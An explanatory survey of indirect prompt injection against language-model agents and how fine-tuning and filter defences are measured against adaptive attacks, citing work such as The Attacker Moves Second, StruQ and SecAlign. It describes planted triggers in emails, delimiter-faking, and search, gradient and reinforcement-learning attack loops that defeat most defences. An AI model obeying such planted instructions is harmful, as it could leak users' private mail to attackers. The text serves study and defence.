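# What injected instructions still get past fine-tuned and filtered language models, and how it is measured

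## Injected instructions, and the two protections meant to stop them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies now build such models into email clients, search engines, coding tools and other software that fetches documents and acts on a user's behalf. Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of risks for software built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection topped this list in August 2026 for the third year in a row, although a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten. OWASP says this is because developers work hard to prevent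 injection, so few clear cases reach the public record. If that is right, incident counts are a poor measure of how well the protections work, and the evidence has to come from deliberately attacking them.

To protect against injected instructions, developers mainly fine-tune the model to ignore instructions from untrusted sources and add filters that block suspect text. Both protections try to make up for the model's lack of a reliable way to tell instructions from other text.

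### One sequence of tokens

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, write the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next:

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n; \Theta)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens so far, and $\Theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. This loop produces everything a chatbot writes and every command issued by an agent, a model that can operate tools. The function has a single input, so instructions and the material to work on go into the same sequence.

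Developers label messages to show who wrote them. OpenAI's message format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, gives every message a role, such as system, developer, user or assistant. Before the model receives the messages, however, software combines them into one sequence. Documentation from Hugging Face, whose software library many developers use to run open models, describes a template that does this, using control tokens to mark the speaker. According to *Templates for Chat Models*, an older version of that documentation, all language models work on linear sequences of tokens and have no built-in special handling for roles. Models respond to the markers because they were trained to. Different models use different markers, and a model that receives the wrong ones performs drastically worse.

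The same gap exists in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it converts tokens into before its later layers process them. In a standard model, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, as *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out. The word "delete" starts out as identical numbers in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email, and the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether to follow it as an instruction or treat it as data. *ASIDE* proposes rotating the embedding of every data token by a fixed 90 degrees, so that its numbers reflect its role from the first layer. The model still has to learn from examples what to do with the difference.

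In principle, a system message outranks a user's message, and the model should treat text from a tool as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much role tags matter inside a model by using probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal values and estimate which role a token has there. They trained the probes on the same ordinary web text wrapped in different role tags, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they ran the probes over a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the model's written-out reasoning got an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent without any tags and 85 per cent when the whole conversation was wrapped in user tags, in which case the probability of "user" was 2 per cent. Writing style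 had more influence than the tags, and the same tendency appeared in the other models they probed. This suggests that role tags are not a reliable boundary, although a probe shows what the internal values encode, which is not quite the same as what the model will do next.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older software fault that developers have largely fixed. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many attacks on language models to a similar lack of separate channels for data and instructions. The name "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, also invites the comparison, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers it dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* because it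 suggests that a similar remedy will work. A database can enforce the separation with a parameterised query, which ensures that the engine never interprets a field's contents as a command. A language model only ever produces a next token, so it has no equivalent safeguard, and he thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they did SQL injection. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on their behalf.

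### An inbox with a planted instruction

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise three unread messages. The first is from a colleague who has moved a meeting to Thursday, the second is a receipt from a shop, and the third is a stranger's note about a new café. The note contains an instruction for any assistant summarising the inbox to finish by recommending the café.

The first time the model runs, its input holds the developer's instructions and the user's request, and it outputs a function call, a line of structured text requesting the unread messages from the email program. The surrounding software carries out the call, appends the three messages to the sequence and runs the model again. The model now computes each next token from a single sequence containing the developer's instructions, the request, the meeting, the receipt and the café note with its extra sentence. A good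 summary would mention that a café has opened. But training has also made the model very good at following commands, and if the extra sentence makes a recommendation the more probable continuation, the summary ends with one that the user will take for the assistant's own.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an account of Google DeepMind's work on its Gemini models, names the parts of this kind of attack. The request is the user prompt, and the three emails are retrieved untrusted data. The trigger is all the text the attacker plants to hijack the model, including the instruction and any wording around it that makes it more likely to work. In the paper's example, the attacker knows that the user regularly asks for a summary of unread mail, and the trigger makes the model issue a further function call that forwards the user's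 private emails to the attacker. The mechanism is the same as in the café example, but the attacker has a different aim and the model has a tool that can carry it out.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The café note is an indirect prompt injection, meaning that the instruction arrives in outside content and the user has no part in the attack. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They saw that once an application retrieves documents, an attacker can attack it without having access to it, by leaving text where it will be retrieved. They likened processing such text to running arbitrary code. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, on applications they had built for the purpose, and on Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4.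 The attacker could place the instruction on a web page or in a public code repository, where somebody's request would later retrieve it, or email it straight to the victim. Bing's sidebar assistant responded to instructions on a page even when a human visitor could not see them.

In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies the hostile text, for instance to make a shop's customer-service bot disclose its confidential instructions. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Sources use the two terms differently. Shi and colleagues class jailbreaks as one type of direct injection, NIST classes both as "direct prompting attacks", and Willison (2024), a programmer, complained on his blog that people keep writing "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking.

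Confusing the two problems matters because a defence has to recognise something different in each. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, usually with a request that would be objectionable from anyone. An indirect injection comes from a third party working against the user, and it may request something ordinary, such as forwarding an email, that is wrong only because of who asked for it. Shi and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly safe model, one that never produces harmful content, could still follow an injected instruction. Attackers sometimes combine the two, using a jailbreak technique to make planted text override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection is the main subject here, but jailbreaks are included where researchers have tested the same defence or attack method on both.

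### Where the two protections sit

Safety fine-tuning works inside the model. A developer trains a finished model further on examples of the behaviour wanted, such as refusing a harmful request or, against injection, doing the user's task while ignoring an instruction found in untrusted data. For the inbox, an example would pair an email containing an injected instruction with a summary that does not obey it. The training alters the weights, so the protection acts during the model's second run, when the trigger is already in the sequence. StruQ and SecAlign, two published methods of this kind, also mark off the data with special tokens, but these tokens are part of the sequence too, and fine-tuning changes only how likely the model is to treat the text they enclose as data. Ye and colleagues distinguish two things a model might learn from this training. It might learn what known attacks look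 like, or it might learn to recognise that text came from a tool and is therefore data. Only the second would carry over to new attacks, but the two can't be told apart on familiar ones.

A filter is a check outside the model that blocks, flags or cleans suspect text in the model's input or output. It can be anything from a list of forbidden phrases to a second language model. An input filter would examine the three emails after the software fetches them and before they join the sequence, and could drop the café note or cut the offending sentence. An output filter would examine what the model has written before the user sees the summary or the email program carries out a function call. Both also have to let harmless text through. A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as attacks. A filter that flagged every email containing an imperative sentence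 would catch the café note, but it would have a high false positive rate because many harmless emails contain one too.

Developers can also limit the damage by restricting the tools and data the model can access, though this doesn't make the model itself more resistant. Coker reports that OWASP advises developers to design the system around the model on the assumption that an attacker will eventually get past its instruction boundary. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice where a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Developers need at least a rough idea of the size of that risk to follow this advice.

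### Attackers, tests and the worst case

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and internal values, and so can calculate how a small change to a trigger would shift the output. A black-box attacker sees only outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who also receive the model's scores, meaning the probabilities behind its words, from those who receive only the words. With scores, an attacker can tell when a failed attempt came close. Shi and colleagues call access to scores "grey-box", a label that NIST applies to many kinds of partial knowledge. White-box tests are useful even when a model's owner keeps the weights secret. NIST defends them as a way to test a system against the worst-case attacker, and triggers optimised on an open-weight model sometimes work on a closed one.

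A static test uses the same list of known attacks against every defence. An adaptive attack is one the attacker develops against the particular defence under test, using its responses as feedback. The attempt budget is the number of tries, queries or tokens the attacker may use on each goal. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, decides whether an attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues use a program that checks whether the output contains the attacker's function call, correctly formatted and including the private information. Many researchers take their goals and setting from AgentDojo, a test environment in which a tool-using agent does office-style tasks while some of the data it reads contains injected instructions.

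The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved, and it depends on the test's stated rules on attempts, access and judging. Residual susceptibility is the chance that a specified kind of attacker, limited to a specified number of attempts, still hijacks the protected model. A developer deciding whether to connect an assistant to a company's mail needs to know the residual susceptibility. The more closely the attacker in the test resembles the specified one, the better the ASR estimates it.

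Ordinary testing measures how a system performs on typical inputs. Shi and colleagues use a battery to explain why that falls short. How often the battery fails in normal use is a matter of safety, while how easily an adversary can make it fail remotely is a matter of security, which concerns the worst case. An average over typical inputs measures safety but is a poor measure of security, because attackers do not pick their inputs at random. If a model ignores 999 triggers out of 1,000, its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent. But an attacker who finds the remaining trigger can send it to every inbox the model serves, and the model may then fail nearly every time.

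Shi and colleagues put the attacker's problem as a search for the best single trigger:

$$x_{adv}^{*} = \arg\max_{x_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{A}\left(M(\text{combine}(x_{user}, d_{priv}, x_{adv})),\, d_{priv}\right)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{user}$ the user's request, $d_{priv}$ the private information, $x_{adv}$ the trigger, and $\mathcal{A}$ the judge's verdict, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average, written $\mathbb{E}$, is over requests and private information, which the attacker cannot control. The maximum is over triggers, which the attacker chooses. The attacker tries out triggers on invented requests and private information, hoping they will also work on real ones. A static test keeps the average but uses a fixed list of triggers instead of searching for the best one.

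In searching for that maximum, Nasr and colleagues follow long-standing practice in computer security and assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. They argue that nobody should consider a defence secure in the way cryptography is if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours. Cryptographers define security against every possible attacker within a given computing limit. No such guarantee is available for language models, since formal worst-case results exist only for small models in toy settings, as Shi and colleagues note. Testers must instead attack the model as hard as they can and count the successes. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed one may mean either that there is no hole or that the testers lacked the time, resources or luck that another attacker will have.

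## Testing a defence with attacks adapted to it

Several defences that stopped almost every attack in static tests have failed nearly every time against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from each failed attempt.

### The loop

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes candidate triggers, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses those to update whatever generates the next batch. The loop ends when a trigger works or the attacker reaches the limit on attempts.

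Someone could attack the inbox assistant described earlier by opening their own account, filling it with invented mail and sending it versions of the café note. Suppose the first version produces a summary that leaves out the café, while the second produces one that mentions the note's request for a recommendation but doesn't follow it. Both fail, but the second comes closer because the instruction at least affected the summary, so the attacker drops the first and writes variations on the second.

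Scoring candidate attacks is difficult because a record of success or failure doesn't show the attacker which candidate came closest when all of them have failed. Attackers therefore look for a graded score. They can use the probability the model gave to the output they want or, if they can't see the model's probabilities, ask a second language model to read the response and rate how close the attempt came. Both scores are only proxies for success, and an optimiser will sometimes raise them without getting any closer to the goal. This happened to Nasr and colleagues during one of their attacks, so they checked their successful triggers by hand.

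Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can learn from the defender's responses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li used a language model as the attacker in 21 scenarios, letting it read the defender's earlier responses over several rounds. The ASR was between 0 and 1 per cent when they counted only the first turn, which is much like a static test because the attacker had not yet seen any response.

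### Four families of attack

Gradient-based attacks need white-box access, because the attacker has to calculate a gradient, which measures how small changes to the input affect the output. This works very well against image classifiers, because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, but a token can't change slightly. The attacker has to calculate the gradient on the embeddings and then switch to a real token nearby, which often loses the predicted improvement. This also takes a lot of computation. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), can use about 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable and used one against only a single defence.

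Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) reached a similar view in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, after testing GCG on AgentDojo. GCG succeeded in at most 24 per cent of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, while a black-box search method succeeded in 45 per cent. The results were no worse when they ignored the gradient and picked replacement tokens at random. Better algorithms may change this. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents devise new methods for optimising token strings. The best method made the 70-billion-weight version of Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to resist injection, output a chosen word every time, while the strongest tuned version of an existing method did so 82 per cent of the time.

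In a reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker is a model in training. It writes triggers, receives a reward for those that score well, and has its weights adjusted so that similar triggers become more likely. Black-box access is enough, although Nasr and colleagues also used the target's output probabilities for several defences. At the start, every trigger fails, so there is nothing to reward. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, addressed this by having another model compare each new trigger with the best one so far. They also froze the attacker's weights to measure how much the training contributed. Without training, success on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 37 to 19 per cent against GPT-5-nano, but only from 98 to 88 per cent against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano.

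Search attacks change the attacker model's input rather than its weights. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model rewrites a few triggers from a pool based on how well they worked, a second model rates the new ones, and the pool keeps the best of several different kinds to stay varied. This requires access only to the target's text output and actions, but it depends on how good the rewriting model is. When Hofer and colleagues searched for single triggers that would work across many tasks, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker raised success against Qwen3-4B from 11 to 45 per cent. Safety training can also interfere with the search. Some of their attacker models refused to write attacks, and others wrote one that included a warning to the target that it was an injection.

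The last family is the human red team, a group of people who attack a system with its owner's consent. They need only a web page that shows the system's responses. People think of attacks that programs don't produce, but they are expensive, they vary widely in skill, and nobody can rerun the same team on a later model.

How strong a defence looks can depend on which of these families a tester chooses. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) attacked a smaller Meta SecAlign model with 8 billion weights. Three search-based methods had average success rates between 11 and 21 per cent with one attempt per goal. Their own attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 87 per cent with one attempt and 100 per cent within ten. A tester who used only the search-based methods would have reported a fairly strong defence. This is why Nasr and colleagues say that a defence is not robust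 if any version of the loop defeats it.

### Twelve defences

The broadest application of this rule is *The Attacker Moves Second* itself, which Nasr and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released in October 2025 and the USENIX Security conference later accepted. They took 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero, and chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, the search attack could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

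| Group | Defence | Automated attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Search | 96% |
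| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Search | 90% or more each |
| Filtering | PIGuard | Search | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Search | 76%; 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Prompting defences add wording to the model's input. Spotlighting uses delimiters to mark which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's static attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these defences. Many of the triggers that worked presented the attacker's action as a step the user's own task required. Reminding the model of the task doesn't stop these triggers, because a model that treats the action as part of the task will carry it out to complete the task.

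The training group consists of models fine-tuned on examples of attacks. Meta SecAlign had a reported ASR of 2 per cent on the static version of AgentDojo, and the search attack raised this to 96 per cent. StruQ's ASR was 100 per cent, but the attacker only had to make the model produce a set phrase, which is easier than making it call a tool with the right details. Nasr and colleagues blame the training data, because a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist that set. *SecPO* (2026), which proposes a successor to Meta SecAlign, likewise attributes the older model's trouble with adaptive attacks to its training on weak, static ones.

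The attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each try against a filter. Many of the successful triggers looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag much harmless mail.

The two secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and treats a failure to repeat it as a sign of injection. The attack redefined the task's terms, which changed the task while the model still repeated the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the retrieved data must have caused them. Even an attacker who knew nothing about MELON had a success rate of 76 per cent on the model Llama 3.3 70B, because the search happened to find triggers that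 took effect only in the real run. With the paper describing MELON, the attacker reached 95 per cent. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but a published defence can't rely on secrecy.

Results for individual models vary more than the headline figures. Without any added defence, the search attack succeeded in every scenario on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, but in 75 per cent on GPT-5 Mini. GPT-5 Mini's figure fell to 47 per cent with Spotlighting and 49 per cent with PIGuard, so "bypassed" for this model means that the attack succeeded in about half of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini as well. They may be right, but they didn't test this.

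The same results also show how many queries the attack needed to succeed. Where it succeeded, it needed a median of 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Fine-tuning therefore more than doubled the median, but the attack still failed against Meta SecAlign in only 4 per cent of scenarios.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each built from an AgentDojo task and an attacker's goal. Participants typed a trigger, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised it. They did not know which defence, if any, was in place. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

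The search attack and the humans faced the same combination of model and defence in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of them within 800 queries, while the humans collectively succeeded in all 29. This comparison overstates the humans' advantage, because it sets one run of a program against up to several hundred people and counts a scenario as a human success if any one of them succeeded. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search. Even this comparison is rough, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others and the search's results varied considerably between runs.

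Success rates per submission look very different. With MELON, 0.4 per cent of submissions against the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 11.1 per cent without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7 per cent succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8 per cent without it. This increase is probably because the two challenges drew different people, or the same people at different stages of practice, rather than because Spotlighting helped attackers that much. That makes these rates an unreliable basis for judging a defence.

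*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a similar number of participants and a wider range of targets. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's reply from revealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate until the competition closed, so the participants had not run out of attacks.

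Attack programs have improved since. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning on a very large scale. They removed the human-written triggers from that competition's scenarios and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5, writing a single trigger without access to the target, did about as well as the human average. It did better when it could test triggers on the target first, and GPT-Red did best. This is consistent with the earlier result, in which hundreds of people together beat a program, because the benchmark here was the average human attack. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack, or whole scenarios, that GPT-Red would miss.

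By late 2026 the human-written triggers had mostly stopped working. None of those in the competition's dataset succeeded against GPT-5.6. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that the triggers succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, and suggest that human red-teaming may be close to saturation. The evidence for saturation is weaker than it looks, because replaying old triggers on a new model is a static test, even when people wrote them. It reveals little about what the same people could do given a week to attack the new model.

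### How strong an attacker to assume

The main complaint against tests of this kind is that they assume too strong an attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, and their search attack reads the victim's full output after every try. Chen and colleagues call this a stronger assumption than indirect injection warrants, because someone who plants text in a web page doesn't normally see how a stranger's assistant responds to it. Florian Tramèr co-wrote both papers, so this is not a dispute between rival groups. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their competition had a similar advantage. They could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew the exact tool call to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out.

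The reply is fairly convincing on computing power. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence holds at all and deliberately did not study how much computation it takes to break one, but their figures show that it took little. Across all their combinations of model and defence, the median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200, so an attacker doesn't need a data centre.

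It is harder to say how much feedback an attacker would get from the target. An attacker can often practise on a private copy, since anyone can buy access to most commercial models. Attackers who can't query the target are much weaker. Hofer and colleagues took gradient-based triggers that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on models from other families. The triggers succeeded less than 2 per cent of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Access to the target model therefore matters a great deal, and full knowledge of the product around it matters a little less.

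A developer's conclusions from a test also depend on how many attempts they assume an attacker will make. The best attack that Hofer and colleagues ran on GPT-5 succeeded in about 5 per cent of individual trials, but over repeated runs it succeeded at least once in 30 per cent of the task combinations.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, varied the attacker. Their attack uses a group of AI agents that search for triggers in parallel and share notes on what has worked. The most resistant target was Gemini 4 Argon, which they tested on 100 scenarios. When the attacker was one of three weaker Gemini models, the group succeeded in almost none of them within 150 queries. When the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, it succeeded in 13 per cent within 150 queries and in 34 per cent with the full budget of 320. Letting one of the weaker attackers read the target's private reasoning also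 raised its success rate from 0 to 8 per cent. Because the results depend so much on the attacker, a success rate reported without a description of the attacker would be close to meaningless.

Kurakin and colleagues wanted to isolate whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source. They switched off the protections outside the model and chose harmless goals, such as an irrelevant tool call, so that the model could not resist an attack by recognising that an action was dangerous. The design makes sense for that purpose, but the 34 per cent is not an estimate for Google's products.

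A second objection concerns the comparison of defences, and Nasr and colleagues largely agree with it. They used different benchmarks, goals and attacks for different defences, and they warn that the figures are not necessarily comparable. PIGuard's 71 per cent therefore does not show that it is better than StruQ. Later work has confirmed the direction of their findings more firmly than the size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the strongest static attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B the average ASR rose from 21.7 to 41.8 per cent, and on a small Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign, which had looked best in the static tests, reached at most 50 per cent, which is a serious failure but well below 96 per cent. Small models may be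 part of the explanation, because a model that struggles with tools will sometimes fail at the attacker's task too.

The original attack is also difficult to repeat, because its code is not public. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the search from the published description, and it succeeded 40 per cent of the time on Qwen3-4B and 14 per cent of the time on banking tasks with GPT-5-nano. A weaker result was to be expected in the GPT-5-nano test, because they gave the rebuilt attack the same small generator model as their own method, whereas the original had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite triggers. Their own attack succeeded in 22 per cent of an especially hard set of tasks on the large Meta SecAlign model. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack with open code that they could reproduce, and it succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios against a Gemini model with its external protections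 switched on. Their own attack succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. Researchers understandably withhold working attack code, but this means outsiders mostly cannot check the strongest figures or extend them to newer models.

The third objection is that most attackers are not this good, and that a defence may be worth having if it stops the careless ones. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they call useful but limited. Their data support it for only some defences. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a standard AgentDojo trigger template succeeded 30 per cent of the time with no defence. PIGuard and MELON reduced this to zero and Protect AI halved it, but with Spotlighting, PromptGuard or Model Armor the template still succeeded 26 to 28 per cent of the time. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74 to 39 per cent.

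These results do not cover all protections. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets in more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary program code, which examined each response before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can work well when the developer knows exactly what must not leave the system. It is much harder to write a rule that decides whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

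Nasr and colleagues also left out systems in which the agent decides its sequence of actions before reading any untrusted text. Their attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, because a planted instruction arrives too late to change the plan. However, such an agent can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what it reads. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a test for systems that control an agent's actions from outside the model, using AgentDojo and an attacker who knows the rules being enforced. As of June 2026, nobody knew whether the near-zero success rates reported for these systems would stay that low under a strong attack by someone who knows the rules.

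## Fine-tuning a model to separate instructions from data, and why optimised attacks defeat it

A check in program code doesn't make the model any harder to mislead. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so that it treats an instruction in an email as part of the email. Much of the published work on this comes from the University of California, Berkeley, some of it with Meta. Sizhe Chen is the first author of the papers on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign, and each later paper starts from a weakness in the previous one. Other researchers could obtain the trained models, so outsiders with full access to the weights have also attacked them.

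### StruQ: reserved delimiters and misplaced instructions

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) propose that applications submit a trusted prompt and untrusted data separately. The model still takes a single sequence, so StruQ has to mark the separation inside that sequence and train the model to respect it.

Ordinary software, called the front end, joins the prompt and the data with delimiters that mark where the instruction, the data and the response begin. The format that StruQ builds on made its delimiters from ordinary characters, using hash signs and the word "instruction", which anyone can type into an email. StruQ replaces them with new tokens used only as delimiters. Each new token starts with the embedding of the ordinary text it replaces, because fine-tuning alone was not enough to learn a usable embedding from scratch.

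The front end also deletes these delimiters from the untrusted data. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, since removing one delimiter can join the characters on either side into another. Without this step, an attacker could fake the end of the model's answer and the start of a new request, which worked 96 per cent of the time on the undefended models. The deletion is a real boundary, like a parameterised database query, because program code enforces it whatever the attacker writes. But it covers only the delimiters, so an instruction in plain English still reaches the model.

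StruQ trains a model to ignore instructions that appear in the data. It starts from a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. Developers normally turn a base model into an assistant by training it on instructions paired with good responses, but the resulting model will follow an instruction wherever it appears. StruQ leaves half of these examples unchanged to keep the model useful. In a quarter, it adds an instruction from another random example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, it also puts a fake response and imitation delimiters before the added instruction. The target is always the response to the genuine prompt. Developers don't have to write malicious text for these examples, because any instruction placed in the data will work.

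Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two models with 7 billion weights each, one from the Llama family and one from the Mistral family. They used 208 test cases, nearly all of which had an injected sentence telling the model to print one particular word. No hand-written attack succeeded more than 2 per cent of the time, and the quality of the models' ordinary responses barely changed. Automated attacks succeeded much more often. A search that used a second language model to write triggers succeeded 9 per cent of the time on Llama and 36 per cent on Mistral. GCG, the gradient-based method that needs white-box access, succeeded 58 per cent of the time on Llama and 56 per cent on Mistral.

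Their explanation is that hand-written attacks use the same wording whatever the user has asked for, while an optimiser fits the wording to the task. Sixty-eight per cent of the triggers that the language-model search produced were close in meaning to the user's instruction. StruQ's training examples pair instructions at random, so they rarely include an injection that looks like part of the user's task.

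### SecAlign: a wanted and an unwanted response

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, argued that optimised attacks defeat StruQ because of its training objective. StruQ minimises $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input with its injection and $y_w$ is the wanted response, so training only raises the probability of the wanted response. That would be enough for an image classifier with ten labels, because raising the probability of the right label lowers the combined probability of the other nine. But a language model with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible responses of length $L$, so it can become more likely to give the wanted response while remaining quite likely to give the attacker's.

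SecAlign therefore shows the model both a wanted and an unwanted response. In one example from the paper, the instruction asks for a Python function for the task in the data. The data is a request to determine whether a number is prime, followed by a question from another example about whether dinosaurs exist. The wanted response is the function, and the unwanted one is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both responses are already in the original dataset, so a short program can produce thousands of such examples by joining strings, without anyone rating responses.

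The training objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers more often use to make a model's answers match what people prefer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big), \qquad g_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and $y_l$ is the unwanted response. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to input $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before this training. The gain $g_i$, where $i$ is $w$ or $l$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of response $y_i$. The constant $\beta$, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, controls how far the model can move away from the frozen copy. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$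 turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the wanted response's gain rises relative to the unwanted one's.

As an invented example, suppose the frozen copy gives the Python function a log-probability of −20 and the dinosaur answer −10, so it would usually follow the injected instruction. When training starts, the two models are identical, both gains are zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. If training moves the log-probabilities to −18 and −60, the gains become 2 and −50, the value inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (2 + 50) = 5.2$, and the loss falls to about 0.006. Nearly all the improvement comes from making the dinosaur answer less likely, which StruQ's objective does not directly reward.

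Measurements on Llama-7B showed the same pattern. StruQ lowered the average log-probability of unwanted responses to about −140, and SecAlign lowered it to about −300. Chen and colleagues also tried three kinds of hand-written attack on five models, and none ever succeeded against SecAlign. The best of their three optimised attacks succeeded 1 to 14 per cent of the time against SecAlign, depending on the model, compared with 27 to 60 per cent against StruQ. A reader could reasonably have concluded that SecAlign had nearly solved the problem.

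### Meta SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy

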